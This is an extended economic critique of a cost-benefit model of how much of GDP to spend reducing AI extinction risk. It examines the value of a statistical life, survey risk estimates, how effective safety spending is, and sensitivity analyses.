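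Martin and Pindyck defend using the VSL for pandemics because even a severe one gives each person only a small chance of dying. They use the VSL to set one parameter, and their formulas then allow for large losses. With a VSL of seven times lifetime consumption and θ = 2, death is as bad as an 88% fall in a living person's consumption. A pandemic that killed 5% of people, roughly as the 1918 flu did, would then be as bad as a 26% cut in everyone's consumption, and one that killed 10% would be as bad as a 41% cut. They find that society should be willing to give up more than 10% of its consumption permanently to eliminate the threat of pandemics.

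Jones's full equation has the same safeguard, because each additional dollar of safety spending reduces well-being by more than the last. So the objection about small risks counts more against his $100,000 shortcut than against the model.

Adding up the VSL across a country gives a total that no country could pay. At $10 million each, 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, or about 110 years of US GDP. No country has to pay that much, because the realistic choice is whether to buy a fraction of a percentage point of safety. The budget becomes a constraint when there are several catastrophes to prevent. *Death and Destruction* (Martin and Pindyck, 2017) describes a society that faces five, each worth averting on its own. It may be right to avert only three, because paying for each programme leaves people poorer and makes the next one harder to afford. Jones suggests including asteroids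 and other dangers through the discount factor. That would capture the chance that something else kills everyone first, but not the money society is already spending to prevent it.

Lashkari asks whether human extinction is equivalent to the death of every individual. It is for Jones's representative agent, who considers a 1% chance of dying alone as bad as a 1% chance of dying with everyone else. Across the US population, the expected number of deaths is 3.4 million in both cases, but a planner with *catastrophe aversion* would pay more to prevent the shared disaster than the scattered deaths.

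Inheritance is one reason to pay more. In Martin and Pindyck's formula, the VSL depends on the difference between what wealth is worth to a person while alive and after death, when it goes to family or others. A worker who takes a dangerous job knows that a spouse and children would keep the house. After extinction nobody would inherit anything, so a VSL from wage studies understates the loss even to people who care only about themselves and their families. A reason to pay less is that extinction would leave nobody to grieve, while scattered deaths leave millions bereaved. The VSL doesn't properly count either effect, and it isn't obvious which is larger.

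Surveys suggest that people who see extinction as uniquely bad do so mostly because they are thinking about the future. Shulman and Thornley cite one in which 23% of people judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. Jones already includes a separate term for future generations, so raising the VSL to reflect concern for them would count them twice.

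Chevalier looks for evidence in government spending on asteroid defence. On her generous estimate, the United States has spent $3 billion on it. She guesses that this halved the risk of an impact fatal to the US or a large part of it, which would save about 4,000 American lives in expectation over ten years. The cost per life is about $0.75 million, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for people ten years older than today. If Jones used $0.75 million instead, even his published equation would give a budget of zero.

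This would show that Americans place a low value on preventing extinction only if another billion dollars would have bought as much safety as the earlier billions did. If the first $3 billion bought the cheap improvements, then $0.75 million was less than the country would have been willing to pay. Chevalier acknowledges that diminishing returns would raise her figure. She also suggests that people may care a lot about extinction but find tiny probabilities hard to judge. She cites a 2023 Pew survey in which only 9% of adults thought that NASA should not work on asteroid defence. The spending record is better evidence of how governments respond to remote dangers than of how much people value their lives.

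### Counting people who do not yet exist

To include future generations, Jones adds a term to the value of surviving: the number of future people counted, as a multiple of today's population, times the value of each of their lives. He values each future life at twice a present person's remaining life, because a newborn has about twice as many years ahead as a 40-year-old. Counting as many future people as are alive today raises optimal spending from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP.

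Jones writes that this is equivalent to tripling the value of life, but tripling it gives only about 27%. The 29.5% results when the value of the present person's life falls from 180 to 135 years of consumption during the ten-year wait while the future person's stays at 360. That treatment is reasonable, since people who aren't yet born lose no years while the danger approaches, but it multiplies the value of life by about 3.7 rather than three.

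Under the same assumption, the average optimal share in his simulations rises from 8.1% to 18.4%, and 84% of the runs justify spending at least 1% of GDP, up from 65%. The budget is zero in 15% of the runs, down from 33%.

Future people matter even more when the equation includes all ten years of cost. The table shows its solutions for larger future populations, using Jones's valuation of each future person.

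| Future populations counted | Optimal share, as published | Optimal share, counting ten years of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.8% | 0% |
| 1 | 29.5% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 49% | 27% |
| 100 | 68% | 49% |

Jones argues that self-interest alone justifies spending to reduce AI risk, and that concern for future generations strengthens the case. With the costs corrected and the risk at 1%, no spending is justified without some concern for future people.

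He calls counting one future population "modest altruism". It is modest by longtermist standards but not for taxpayers, because in the published equation it adds almost 14% of GDP to the budget, or about $11,600 a year for each American. Counting a hundred future populations would leave people less than a third of their income to live on, and many longtermists expect the future to hold far more people than that.

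### Shulman and Thornley's case without longtermism

Those larger budgets illustrate why Shulman and Thornley want governments to leave this argument out of their calculations. A policy that gave overwhelming weight to the loss of future generations would require higher taxes on consumption and cuts to pensions, medical care and the arts. It might also restrict technology so tightly that people alive today missed out on cures. Voters would throw out such a government. Under cost-benefit analysis, governments ask people to pay roughly what their own safety is worth to them. US agencies have had to use this method for major regulations since the Reagan administration.

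Shulman and Thornley estimate the risk that nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or AI will kill at least 5 billion people. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risk over a century, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Combined, these give at least a 17% chance of catastrophe in a hundred years, or about 1.85% in a decade. Because such an event would kill at least five of every nine people, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one during the next decade. Shulman and Thornley note that this is about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

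They then propose a set of measures that they expect to cost less than $400 billion over the decade. These include vaccine research, a network to monitor waste water for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They assume the package would lower the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. Even with a VSL of only $7 million, a discount rate of 7%, every cost falling at the start of the decade and every benefit at the end, the lives saved are worth $646 billion. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so the package is worth $517 billion to them alone, which is still more than it would cost.

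Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic. With that reduction, a VSL of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

The argument supports much higher spending without appealing to distant generations, but the budget is far smaller than Jones's. Spending $400 billion over ten years is about 0.13% of US GDP a year, an eighth of Jones's 1%. They allow at most $10 billion of that for AI safety and governance, or roughly 0.003% of GDP a year. They don't say that AI deserves no more than this, but they don't argue for spending 1% of GDP on it either, so their paper doesn't support that figure.

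They also argue that a government guided by cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a longtermist one, because the best measures pass a cost-benefit test and later ones add little. If safer laboratories and waste-water monitoring would each halve the risk of an engineered pandemic, adding the second measure removes only another quarter of the original risk. Jones's published equation gives fairly similar results. The selfish budget removes 67% of the risk that money can remove, and a budget set by counting a hundred future populations removes 99% at more than four times the cost. But if ten years of cost are counted, the selfish budget removes nothing and the longtermist one removes 97%. The two policies reduce risk by similar amounts only if some measures are cheap and effective enough to pass the cost-benefit test.

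Shulman and Thornley would let citizens decide how much future people count in funding projects that mainly help the distant future, such as refuges where survivors could rebuild after a disaster. Governments would add up what people are willing to pay because of their moral commitments. The US Justice Department used similar reasoning in a rule on disabled access, noting that the benefits would justify the costs even if people who don't use wheelchairs were willing to pay only pennies each on average. If Americans were willing to give $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. The $5 is only an illustration, but it suggests that voters may choose far less than the $11,600 per person a year that Jones gets by counting one future population.

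Most of the difference between the two papers comes from how effective they assume spending to be. Shulman and Thornley support their figure of 0.1 percentage points with a thought experiment. They think the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of a thousand worlds that fit the evidence about ours. If the same $400 billion went to AI safety at Jones's baseline effectiveness, it would lower the average American's chance of death by about 0.0045 percentage points, a twelfth of what Shulman and Thornley assume, and save about 15,000 American lives in expectation. At $10 million each, those lives are worth about $150 billion, so the programme would fail the test by a wide margin.

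## The size of the risk and how much of it money can remove

Once a government has a value of life, it can calculate what a given cut in risk is worth. Its budget also depends on how large the risk is, how long society has to act and how much of the risk money can remove. None of these has a market price. Jones picks values for all of them and then changes one at a time. The table gives his results, and its last column adds the return on the first dollar of safety spending when the equation includes every year's cost.

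| Input changed | Optimal share of GDP, as published | Mitigable risk removed | First dollar's return, counting every year's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% | 67% | $0.42 |
| Unmitigated risk (δ0) 0.5% | 8.3% | 44% | $0.21 |
| Unmitigated risk (δ0) 2% | 23.2% | 80% | $0.85 |
| Time of perils (T) 5 years | 16.9% | 44% | $0.52 |
| Time of perils (T) 20 years | 10.2% | 76% | $0.26 |
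| Mitigable fraction (φ) 0.2 | 5.9% | 33% | $0.17 |
| Mitigable fraction (φ) 0.8 | 20.8% | 76% | $0.68 |
| Effectiveness (ξ) 0.2 | 7.2% | 15% | $0.14 |
| Effectiveness (ξ) 0.8 | 12.5% | 87% | $0.98 |

In the last column, even the first dollar spent brings less benefit than it costs, so the corrected budget is zero in every row. The published shares are still useful because, in the rows with a ten-year period, they are the correct answers for a risk ten times as high.

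### What the 1% refers to

Jones sets the unmitigated risk (δ0), the chance that AI kills everyone if nobody spends anything to prevent it, at 1% and lets it vary from 0% to 2% in his main simulations. Doubling the risk from 1% to 2% raises the published optimal share of GDP by less than half, because each further dollar buys less safety and reduces well-being more. When he lets the risk go as high as 10%, the average optimal share rises from 8.1% to 20.7%, and the proportion of runs with a budget of zero falls from 33% to 13%.

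The survey he cites has higher numbers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The median was 10% for a version that named human inability to control AI as the cause, and 5% for a version that set a limit of 100 years.

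None of these figures is δ0. The survey question includes disempowerment, while Jones's value of life covers only death. The figures also cover different time periods. A 5% risk spread evenly over a century is about 0.5% a decade, half of Jones's baseline, but someone who expects very powerful AI soon would put most of that risk in the next decade or two. Jones is inconsistent about the period. His rough calculation takes 1% over two decades as a reasonable benchmark, but his baseline assumes 1% over one decade.

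Those two differences make the survey answers too high for Jones's purpose, but a third makes them too low. Jones needs the risk with no mitigation, whereas a researcher who says 5% has presumably assumed that companies and governments will do something to reduce it. If a respondent thinks the unmitigated risk is 20% and expects safety work to remove three-quarters of it, they would answer 5%.

One later survey comes closer to Jones's definition. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the question from Grace and colleagues, adding the word "unimpeded" in brackets, and put it to the audience at a Harvard event. The mean answer before the event was 50.5%. But the respondents had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, they picked their answers from ranges, and they answered more than two years after the 2023 survey, so it's impossible to say how much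 of the difference comes from the added word.

It isn't even clear that AI has a no-mitigation risk, meaning the risk if nobody tried to reduce it. A reader's comment under an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, explains why. One can estimate the risk from asteroids as if nobody tried to deflect them, but AI companies try to make their systems controllable because customers want products that follow instructions, so there is no natural line between developing AI and making it safe.

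The simplest fix is to read δ0 as the risk on the present course and x as spending beyond what people already plan, which better fits the probabilities from surveys. On Jones's risk curve, this change would hardly matter at today's level of spending, since even $31 billion, a thousandth of a year's GDP, removes only 0.07% of the mitigable risk. But it would matter a great deal if survey respondents expect governments to launch enormous programmes once the danger becomes obvious.

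There are also reasons to doubt the survey answers. The median probability for extinction from losing control of AI was twice the median for extinction from AI advances in general, even though the first risk is only part of the second. This could happen because different people answered the two questions, but that doesn't make either number more reliable. Only 15% of the researchers who received the survey took part. Grace and colleagues also cite a related study in which college graduates gave estimates nearly six orders of magnitude apart depending on how the researchers asked. Estimates were much lower when people first saw example odds of other unlikely events.

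### Whether such a number can guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not act on these probability estimates at all, because nobody has a good way to arrive at them. They don't object in principle to putting probabilities on unique events.

Human extinction caused by AI has no record of comparable past events from which to estimate its probability, as insurers have for car crashes. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think that animal extinctions or the industrial revolution can substitute for one. Forecasters can sometimes use theory instead. Astronomers, for example, use physics to extrapolate from thousands of observed small asteroid impacts to the frequency of large ones. No such theory exists for AI risk, which depends on technical progress and on how people govern it. Estimates of AI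 risk therefore rest on personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as feelings dressed up as numbers.

A forecaster's track record can't validate the risk estimate either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%, and so badly overestimates every one-in-a-million event. Yet it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score higher under one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. This matters for Jones, whose published equation gives 15.8% of GDP at a risk of 1% and nothing at 0.1%, because a government couldn't use past forecasts to decide which of the two risks to believe.

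Narayanan and Kapoor warn about expected-cost calculations like Jones's. In such calculations, even a 1% risk to billions of lives seems to call for raising safety spending by orders of magnitude or stopping AI development. They want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Molly Hickman (2024) of the forecasting site Metaculus replies that "negligible" is a forecast too. She points out that Narayanan and Kapoor also say restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and asks by how much. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay similarly argues that if nobody can estimate the risk, policies ought to work whether it is high or negligible.

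Hickman also thinks that putting numbers on the risk helps people find out what they disagree about. Suppose one person puts the risk at one in a million and another at 10%, and then an AI-enabled cyberattack shuts down the US power grid for a day. The first person, who thought such an attack very unlikely, might move to one in a thousand, while the second, who had expected it, barely moves. They can see from how their numbers changed that they had disagreed about how likely such an attack was long before it happened.

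In Jones's equation, spending nothing is right only if the risk is low enough or spending is ineffective enough. Both are claims about the world, and anyone who treats zero as the safe default has to defend at least one of them. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof lies with people who want to restrict others' freedom. That argument is reasonable against a ban on releasing AI models but weaker against a research grant. Its strength against a tax of $310 billion a year, 1% of US GDP, is somewhere in between.

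The objection weakens the case for large budgets more than the case for small ones. Shulman and Thornley say that their risk estimates needn't be accurate, because it is often enough for the risk to exceed some low value. That is a fair argument for cheap measures with a large effect, but it doesn't help someone choose between spending 8% and 16% of GDP, because the best budget rises almost in proportion to the assumed risk. Jones told Gilson that the case for action rests on the risk being "there and not zero" and on the high value of life. His own model doesn't support that, since it gives a budget of zero for a risk of 0.1%.

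Past pandemics provide some evidence about one of Jones's two disasters, an engineered virus, but there is no similar evidence about the other, a loss of control over AI. Pandemics as bad as Covid-19 have happened about once a century. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, which would make it worth spending up to $32 billion a year to lower the annual chance of another by 0.2 percentage points. They think their vaccine, laboratory and monitoring measures would achieve that for less. These measures would also help against a virus designed with AI, and a government could fund them without believing any estimate of extinction risk.

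### How long the danger lasts

The time of perils (T) is the number of years before the risk comes due. It enters Jones's equation in three places.

A longer period gives society more years in which to spend. If that were the only effect, the optimal share would be 13.3% of GDP with five years, 15.8% with ten and 13.3% with twenty. The share is lower with five years than with ten because the same annual share buys less safety in total, which makes high spending less worthwhile. It is also lower with twenty years, because spending accumulates so quickly that returns diminish at a lower annual share.

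The second effect is that a longer wait leaves fewer years of life at stake. Jones's 40-year-old has 35 years left if the danger arrives in five years, 30 if it arrives in ten and 20 if it arrives in twenty. Discounting then reduces the value of those years by 5%, 10% or 18%. Surviving is therefore worth 150 years of consumption with a five-year wait, 122 with a ten-year wait and 74 with a twenty-year wait.

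With five years, the higher value of survival more than offsets the lack of time, and the share of GDP is 16.9%. With twenty years, it falls to 10.2%. Total spending still rises with the length of the period, from 0.8 of a year's GDP over five years to 1.6 over ten and 2.0 over twenty.

Part of this pattern comes from the mismatch of units, which understates the cost fivefold when T is 5 and twentyfold when T is 20. Once the equation includes every year's cost, a longer period no longer makes money more effective, because a dollar buys the same amount of safety in a short period as in a long one. That leaves only the shorter remaining life and the discounting, which both reduce the return on safety spending as T grows.

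Extra years probably help because research takes time, an effect that Jones's model omits. Gan borrows a judgement from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that a stricter safety regime would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Gan interprets this as the effect of a 12-month pause in capability research, with safety research keeping only its usual share of computing power. On that interpretation, a year's delay removes nearly half of the risk without giving safety research a larger share, though the figures are judgements rather than measurements.

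### What a year's GDP is supposed to buy

Jones assumes values for the mitigable fraction (φ) and the effectiveness of spending (ξ) rather than estimating them, and he cites no study to support his choices. Both are 0.5 in the baseline. His simulations draw φ uniformly from 0 to 1 and ξ uniformly from 0 to 0.99.

The budget depends on the mitigable fraction φ only through its product with the risk δ0. This makes φ as important as the risk, although people argue about it much less. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 20% but thinks money could remove only a twentieth of it gets the same budget as someone who puts the risk at 1% and thinks money could remove all of it.

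The right value of φ depends on where the danger comes from. It could be close to 1 if the main problem is technical and researchers can solve it. It would be low if one careless developer anywhere could cause the catastrophe, because a solution that most companies adopt wouldn't protect anyone from a company that ignores it. Grace and colleagues found that 57% of respondents thought the alignment problem (getting AI systems to do what people want) was harder or much harder than other problems in AI. This is evidence about the problem's difficulty, but it doesn't determine φ, because enough spending might solve even a hard problem, and nobody might enforce the solution to an easy one.

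At the baseline effectiveness, spending a year of US GDP, about $31 trillion, lowers the risk only from 1% to 0.75%. Recommended spending under the published equation is still more than 1.5 times that amount over the decade.

The optimal share of GDP first rises with ξ and then falls. In the published equation, the first dollar returns $1.36 when ξ is 0.2, $4.23 when it is 0.5 and $9.82 when it is 0.8. At 0.2, the return starts so close to $1 that a modest budget brings it down to break-even. At 0.8, the agent soon removes most of the mitigable risk, so further spending can reduce it only a little.

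Jones's baseline value for effectiveness, ξ = 0.5, produces nearly the largest budget of any value, even though it looks like the neutral choice. It gives 15.8% of GDP, while the share peaks at about 15.9% when ξ is near 0.47 and falls to 6.9% when ξ is 0.99. When the equation includes ten years of cost, the share peaks at the top of his range for ξ, at just over 2% of GDP. With the risk at 1% and the other inputs at their baseline values, no level of effectiveness could then justify spending more than that on the exponential curve.

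Jones's range is also skewed towards spending being ineffective. Even at its most favourable value, halving the mitigable risk takes 15% of a year's GDP, or about $4.7 trillion. The range therefore excludes the view, held by most advocates of safety research, that tens or hundreds of billions of dollars would make a large difference.

### Published guesses about risk reduced per dollar

Evidence about how well spending reduces existential risk is indirect, because nobody can run a randomised trial on human extinction. Researchers usually measure effectiveness by the cost of removing 0.01 percentage points of risk. In Jones's baseline, removing the first 0.01 points costs about $890 billion and, at his value of life, is worth about $380 billion to the United States.

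Other cost estimates are far lower. Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package would cost $40 billion per 0.01 percentage points of risk removed on their cautious assumption, and $8 billion on the one they consider more realistic. But most of the money would go to pandemic measures, and they count catastrophes that leave billions of survivors, so these figures are weak evidence of what AI safety spending alone would achieve.

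*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere, 2026), written several years before its publication date, estimates the cost of reducing risk through AI safety research. It assumes the AI safety community has 300 to 10,000 people, who each cost $70,000 to $150,000 a year and have worked for three to seven years. Dividing their total cost by the risk they have removed gives $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per 0.01 percentage points, with a median of $27 million.

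That range depends almost entirely on one input, the amount of risk that the community has removed so far. NunoSempere puts it between 0.01% and 2%, reasoning that it can't be completely insignificant and is definitely below 5%. SoGive, which commissioned the work, has doubts about all four inputs. The estimate is also an average over past work, when the field was small and researchers could choose the most promising problems. It would be surprising if $1.3 billion could remove all of the mitigable risk in Jones's baseline, as a rate of $27 million per 0.01 points implies.

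NunoSempere also collects guesses from others. One forum user put the price at $100 million to $1 billion, from a gut feeling about the available grants. The research group Rethink Priorities used an illustrative project that removes 0.6% of existential risk for $8 billion to $20 billion. NunoSempere converts this to between $1.6 million and $4 million per 0.01 points. That must be a mistake, because 0.6% is sixty times 0.01 points, and dividing by sixty gives $133 million to $333 million.

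Several larger figures in the same collection, such as $20 billion from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, are estimates of willingness to pay, not of cost. NunoSempere thinks that confusing the two has inflated the valuations of longtermist projects.

The result of Jones's equation depends heavily on these prices. In the next table, each price is the cost of removing the first 0.01 points of risk. The table keeps the exponential curve and the 0.5 points of mitigable risk, and it counts all ten years of cost.

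| Cost of the first 0.01 points | Where the figure comes from | Optimal share of GDP a year |
|---|---|---|
| $890 billion | Jones's baseline | 0% |
| $40 billion | Shulman and Thornley, cautious | 1.4% |
| $8 billion | Shulman and Thornley, preferred | 0.5% |
| $1.25 billion | NunoSempere, top of the range | 0.12% |
| $27 million | NunoSempere, median | 0.004% |

A budget of 1% of GDP is right only if the effectiveness of safety spending is in the middle of this range. If spending is as ineffective as Jones assumes, none of it is worthwhile. If it is as effective as NunoSempere's median, about $1.3 billion a year removes nearly all the risk that money can remove. Someone who thinks AI safety research is extremely good value can therefore cite Jones's 1% only if they also believe that its returns diminish slowly.

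Surveys of experts haven't filled the gap. Grace and colleagues found that 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, but they did not ask how much risk a given budget would remove, which is the input required for Jones's equation. Researchers could ask for it in a structured exercise like the one NunoSempere suggests, in which participants write down their estimates, read one another's reasons and then revise. The answers would be guesses about the right quantity, but they would still have all the problems that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

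### Researchers and computing power

On NunoSempere's highest assumptions, the entire AI safety community costs $1.5 billion a year. One percent of US GDP is about 200 times that, enough to employ two million safety researchers at salaries of $150,000. Far fewer people have the right skills, and training that many would take a good part of the decade. NunoSempere notes in passing that money may not be the limiting factor, and many people in the field would say the same about their current, much smaller budgets.

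Because researchers are scarce, extra money at first raises wages or draws people from other AI work. Paying the same people more for the same work would not reduce risk. Drawing people from capability research might reduce it by slowing AI down, an effect that Jones leaves out.

If AI systems can do safety research themselves, a government or company can buy more of it by buying chips, and the supply of human researchers matters less. The effectiveness of spending would then depend on how much safety knowledge each extra unit of computing power produces.

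Gan's model of an AI lab is one of the few attempts to specify how much faster a lab learns about safety when it does more safety research. The lab starts with 5% of its computing power in safety research. At that level, half of what it learns about safety would come without that research, for example from studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the share of computing power in safety research. Doubling the share to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth, and nearly tripling it to 14.8% speeds it up by 36%.

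Even with these steep diminishing returns, safety spending in Gan's model greatly reduces the probability of catastrophe, from 75% to 51% in the main scenario and from 25% to 14% in a lower-risk one. That is a much better return than in Jones's model, where spending a year of GDP lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. But Gan set the productivity of safety research to match the 12-month pause judgement, and says that this choice makes the research productive. The square root is also an assumption. The model therefore shows what would follow if safety research worked this well, but it isn't evidence that it does.

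Gan assumes that safety learning depends on the share of computing power that goes to safety, not on the amount. Under this assumption, if public money doubled a lab's chips and the lab divided them as before, capability research would speed up but safety research would not. The money would help only if it raised safety's share. For work that AI systems carry out on their own, it is at least as plausible that ten times the computing power would produce much more safety research, whatever the rest of the lab is doing. No experiment in either paper settles which assumption is right.

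People in the field also disagree about whether automated safety research is workable or mostly a hope. If humans have to check the results before anyone can rely on them, the shortage of researchers will limit how much can be checked. Some spending could also increase the risk. Gan includes cases in which safety work also advances capability. NunoSempere raises the possibility that the AI safety community has done harm overall by drawing attention to how powerful AI might become, and points to its involvement in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Jones's curve can't represent this, because it has spending either reducing the risk or leaving it unchanged.

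### If the first dollars do the most good

Jones's exponential curve makes the first trillion dollars almost as productive as the first million. Research funding seldom works like that, because the first grants usually go to the best people and the most promising ideas, leaving less promising ones for later grants.

A square root captures this better. Suppose that the mitigable risk shrinks with the square root of spending inside the exponential, so that the remaining risk is

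δ = (1 − φ)δ0 + φδ0·exp(−0.693√z)

where z is total spending in years of GDP. Jones's baseline curve is the same formula with z in place of √z. Both curves remove half of the mitigable risk for one year's GDP, so they agree about ξ. They disagree about everything else.

| Total spending | Mitigable risk removed, Jones's curve | Mitigable risk removed, square-root curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of a year's GDP ($31 billion) | 0.07% | 2.2% |
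| 1% ($310 billion) | 0.7% | 6.7% |
| 10% ($3.1 trillion) | 6.7% | 20% |
| 100% ($31 trillion) | 50% | 50% |
| 200% ($62 trillion) | 75% | 62% |

The square-root curve is vertical at zero spending, so spending nothing is never optimal. With this curve, optimal spending would be above zero even in the third of Jones's simulations where he finds it to be zero.

The amounts that replace them are often small. With his baseline inputs and all ten years of cost counted, the optimal budget rises from zero to 0.34% of GDP a year, or a little over $100 billion. That is close to the third of 1% of GDP that Jones calls straightforward to justify at the end of his August 2025 slides. At a risk of 0.1%, the square-root curve gives only about $1.3 billion a year, because a risk one-tenth as large justifies roughly one-hundredth of the spending.

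The same curve reduces the budget when the risk is high. At a 5% risk, the optimal share is 4.0% of GDP a year, compared with 8.3% on Jones's exponential curve. With the published equation and its 1% risk, the share falls from 15.8% to 8.6%. Once the cheap reductions have been made, each further dollar removes less risk on the square-root curve than on the exponential one, so there is less reason to keep spending.

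The steeper curve also helps explain why the published guesses put the cost of reducing risk so far below what Jones's effectiveness implies. On the square-root curve, removing 0.01 points of risk costs about $5 billion on average over the first $1 billion of spending, and about $90 billion over the first $310 billion. People who study small grants and people who imagine national programmes could therefore both be roughly right. But $5 billion is still far above NunoSempere's median, so fully reconciling the two figures would require an even steeper curve or more mitigable risk.

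Returns could also start slowly and then improve. An international inspection system might cost $3 trillion over the decade and achieve nothing until every major AI developer had joined. If it then removed 0.1 percentage points of risk, the benefit to the United States would be about $3.8 trillion at Jones's value of life, so the system would be worth building. But Jones's test for a zero budget depends only on the return on the first dollar, which here is zero, so under that test the best budget would be nothing.

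## How far the inputs must move to change the answer

No single modest change to an input lowers Jones's baseline from 15.8% of GDP to 1%, but a few modest changes together do.

### Break-even values

The optimal share is exactly 1% of GDP if the unmitigated risk (δ0) is 0.26% instead of the baseline 1%. At that share, the left side of Jones's equation is exp(6.93 × 0.01), or 1.072. The right side is 4.23 × 0.99², or 4.15, at the baseline risk, and it shrinks in proportion to the risk. The two sides are therefore equal when the risk is 1.072/4.15, or 26%, of its baseline value.

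The table gives the break-even value of each input with the others held at baseline. The last column gives the break-even values when the equation includes all the years of cost. The baseline budget is then zero, so an input has to become more favourable to spending to change the answer.

| Input | Baseline | Gives 1% of GDP, as published | Gives 1% of GDP, counting every year's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
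| Effectiveness (ξ) | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.87 |
| Unmitigated risk (δ0) | 1% | 0.26% | 2.6% |
| Mitigable fraction (φ) | 0.5 | 0.13 | None |
| Value of a statistical life | $10 million | $2.6 million | $26 million |
| Time of perils (T) | 10 years | 1.8 or 37 years | None |
| Relative risk aversion (θ) | 2 | 137 | None |

To bring the share of GDP down to 1% in the published equation, effectiveness would have to fall by 69%, the smallest change needed in any input. The risk, the mitigable fraction and the VSL would each have to fall by 74%. The last two inputs in the table can't realistically bring the share down that far.

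The ranking changes if the inputs are ordered by how easy their break-even values are to believe. A VSL of $2.6 million is below even the $3 million to $4 million estimated from soldiers' re-enlistment decisions, and of the estimates discussed so far, only the gunpoint value and Chevalier's asteroid figure are lower. A risk of 0.26% is easier to believe. It is slightly below the death rate from Covid-19, and many people who find AI extinction far-fetched would put the risk lower still. Low values for the mitigable fraction and effectiveness are even easier to believe, because no measurement contradicts them. Someone who thinks money can remove only an eighth of the danger, or that a full year's GDP would remove less than a sixth of the mitigable part, already disagrees with the 1% figure.

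In Jones's model, a small change in risk also separates an optimal budget of 1% of GDP from a budget of zero. The published optimum is 1% at a risk of 0.26% and falls to zero at 0.24%. Jones maps the combinations of inputs that justify spending at least 0.5% of GDP, and notes that a map with the cutoff at zero looks "extremely similar". Most combinations that justify spending anything therefore justify spending at least 0.5%.

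### Smaller changes in combination

Changing one input at a time makes the result look less sensitive than it is. The risk, the mitigable fraction and the VSL enter the equation only as a product, so halving two of them has the same effect as cutting one to a quarter. Halving either the risk or the VSL lowers the published share to 8.3% of GDP, but halving both lowers it to 0.6%.

If effectiveness is lowered too, each input can change by less. A sceptic who sets all four inputs 27% below Jones's values gets a budget of 1% of GDP. Each of the resulting values would be hard to call unreasonable on its own: a risk of 0.73%, a mitigable fraction of 0.36, an effectiveness of 0.36, and a VSL of $7.3 million.

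When the equation counts every year's cost, the optimal share of GDP rises from zero to 1% if the risk is raised to 1.4%, the mitigable fraction to 0.69 and the value of a statistical life to $13.7 million, an increase of 37% in each. These values aren't unreasonable either.

### Ten million draws

Jones deals with the uncertainty through a Monte Carlo exercise, which solves the equation many times with randomly drawn inputs. Each of his ten million runs draws five inputs from uniform distributions, in which every value in a range is equally likely:

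| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Unmitigated risk (δ0) | 0% to 2% |
| Mitigable fraction (φ) | 0 to 1 |
| Effectiveness (ξ) | 0 to 0.99 |
| Value of a statistical life | $5 million to $15 million |
| Time of perils (T) | 5 to 20 years |

The other inputs stay at their baseline values. Jones also runs two variants, one that adds modest altruism towards future people and one that lets the risk go up to 10%. The first three columns of results are his. The last column applies his ranges to the equation with every year's cost included.

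| Version | Average optimal share | Runs at 1% of GDP or more | Runs at zero | Runs at zero, counting every year's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish baseline | 8.1% | 65.1% | 33.1% | About 85% |
| Modest altruism | 18.4% | 84.2% | 15.0% | About 55% |
| Risk up to 10% | 20.7% | 86.5% | 12.8% | About 50% |

Fewer than 2% of the baseline runs give an optimal share between zero and 1% of GDP, which reflects the narrow gap between the break-even values. When all the costs are counted, only about 12% of the baseline runs justify spending 1% or more, and the average optimal share is about half of 1%. So with this correction, the claim that most combinations of inputs support spending 1% no longer holds in the selfish case.

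Even in the published version, 65.1% is only the share of Jones's chosen ranges in which the equation gives at least 1% of GDP, not the probability that spending 1% is justified. Ten million draws measure that share to within a few hundredths of a percentage point, but they don't show whether the ranges are right. Every run also uses the same exponential risk curve, so the percentage doesn't reflect doubt about the curve.

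In the abstract of the published chapter, Jones limits the claim to "most of the scenarios and parameter combinations considered". Gilson drops this qualification, writing that the modelling suggests optimal spending "should be at least 1%" of GDP, although the optimum is zero in a third of the runs.

### What the uniform ranges do

About 13% of draws for the risk, 13% for the mitigable fraction and 16% for effectiveness fall below that input's break-even value. No draws for the VSL do. When the risk and the mitigable fraction are drawn together and the other inputs stay at baseline, the share of runs with spending below 1% of GDP rises from 13% to 24%, because the product of two middling values can be small. Drawing the other inputs as well raises the share to about 35%.

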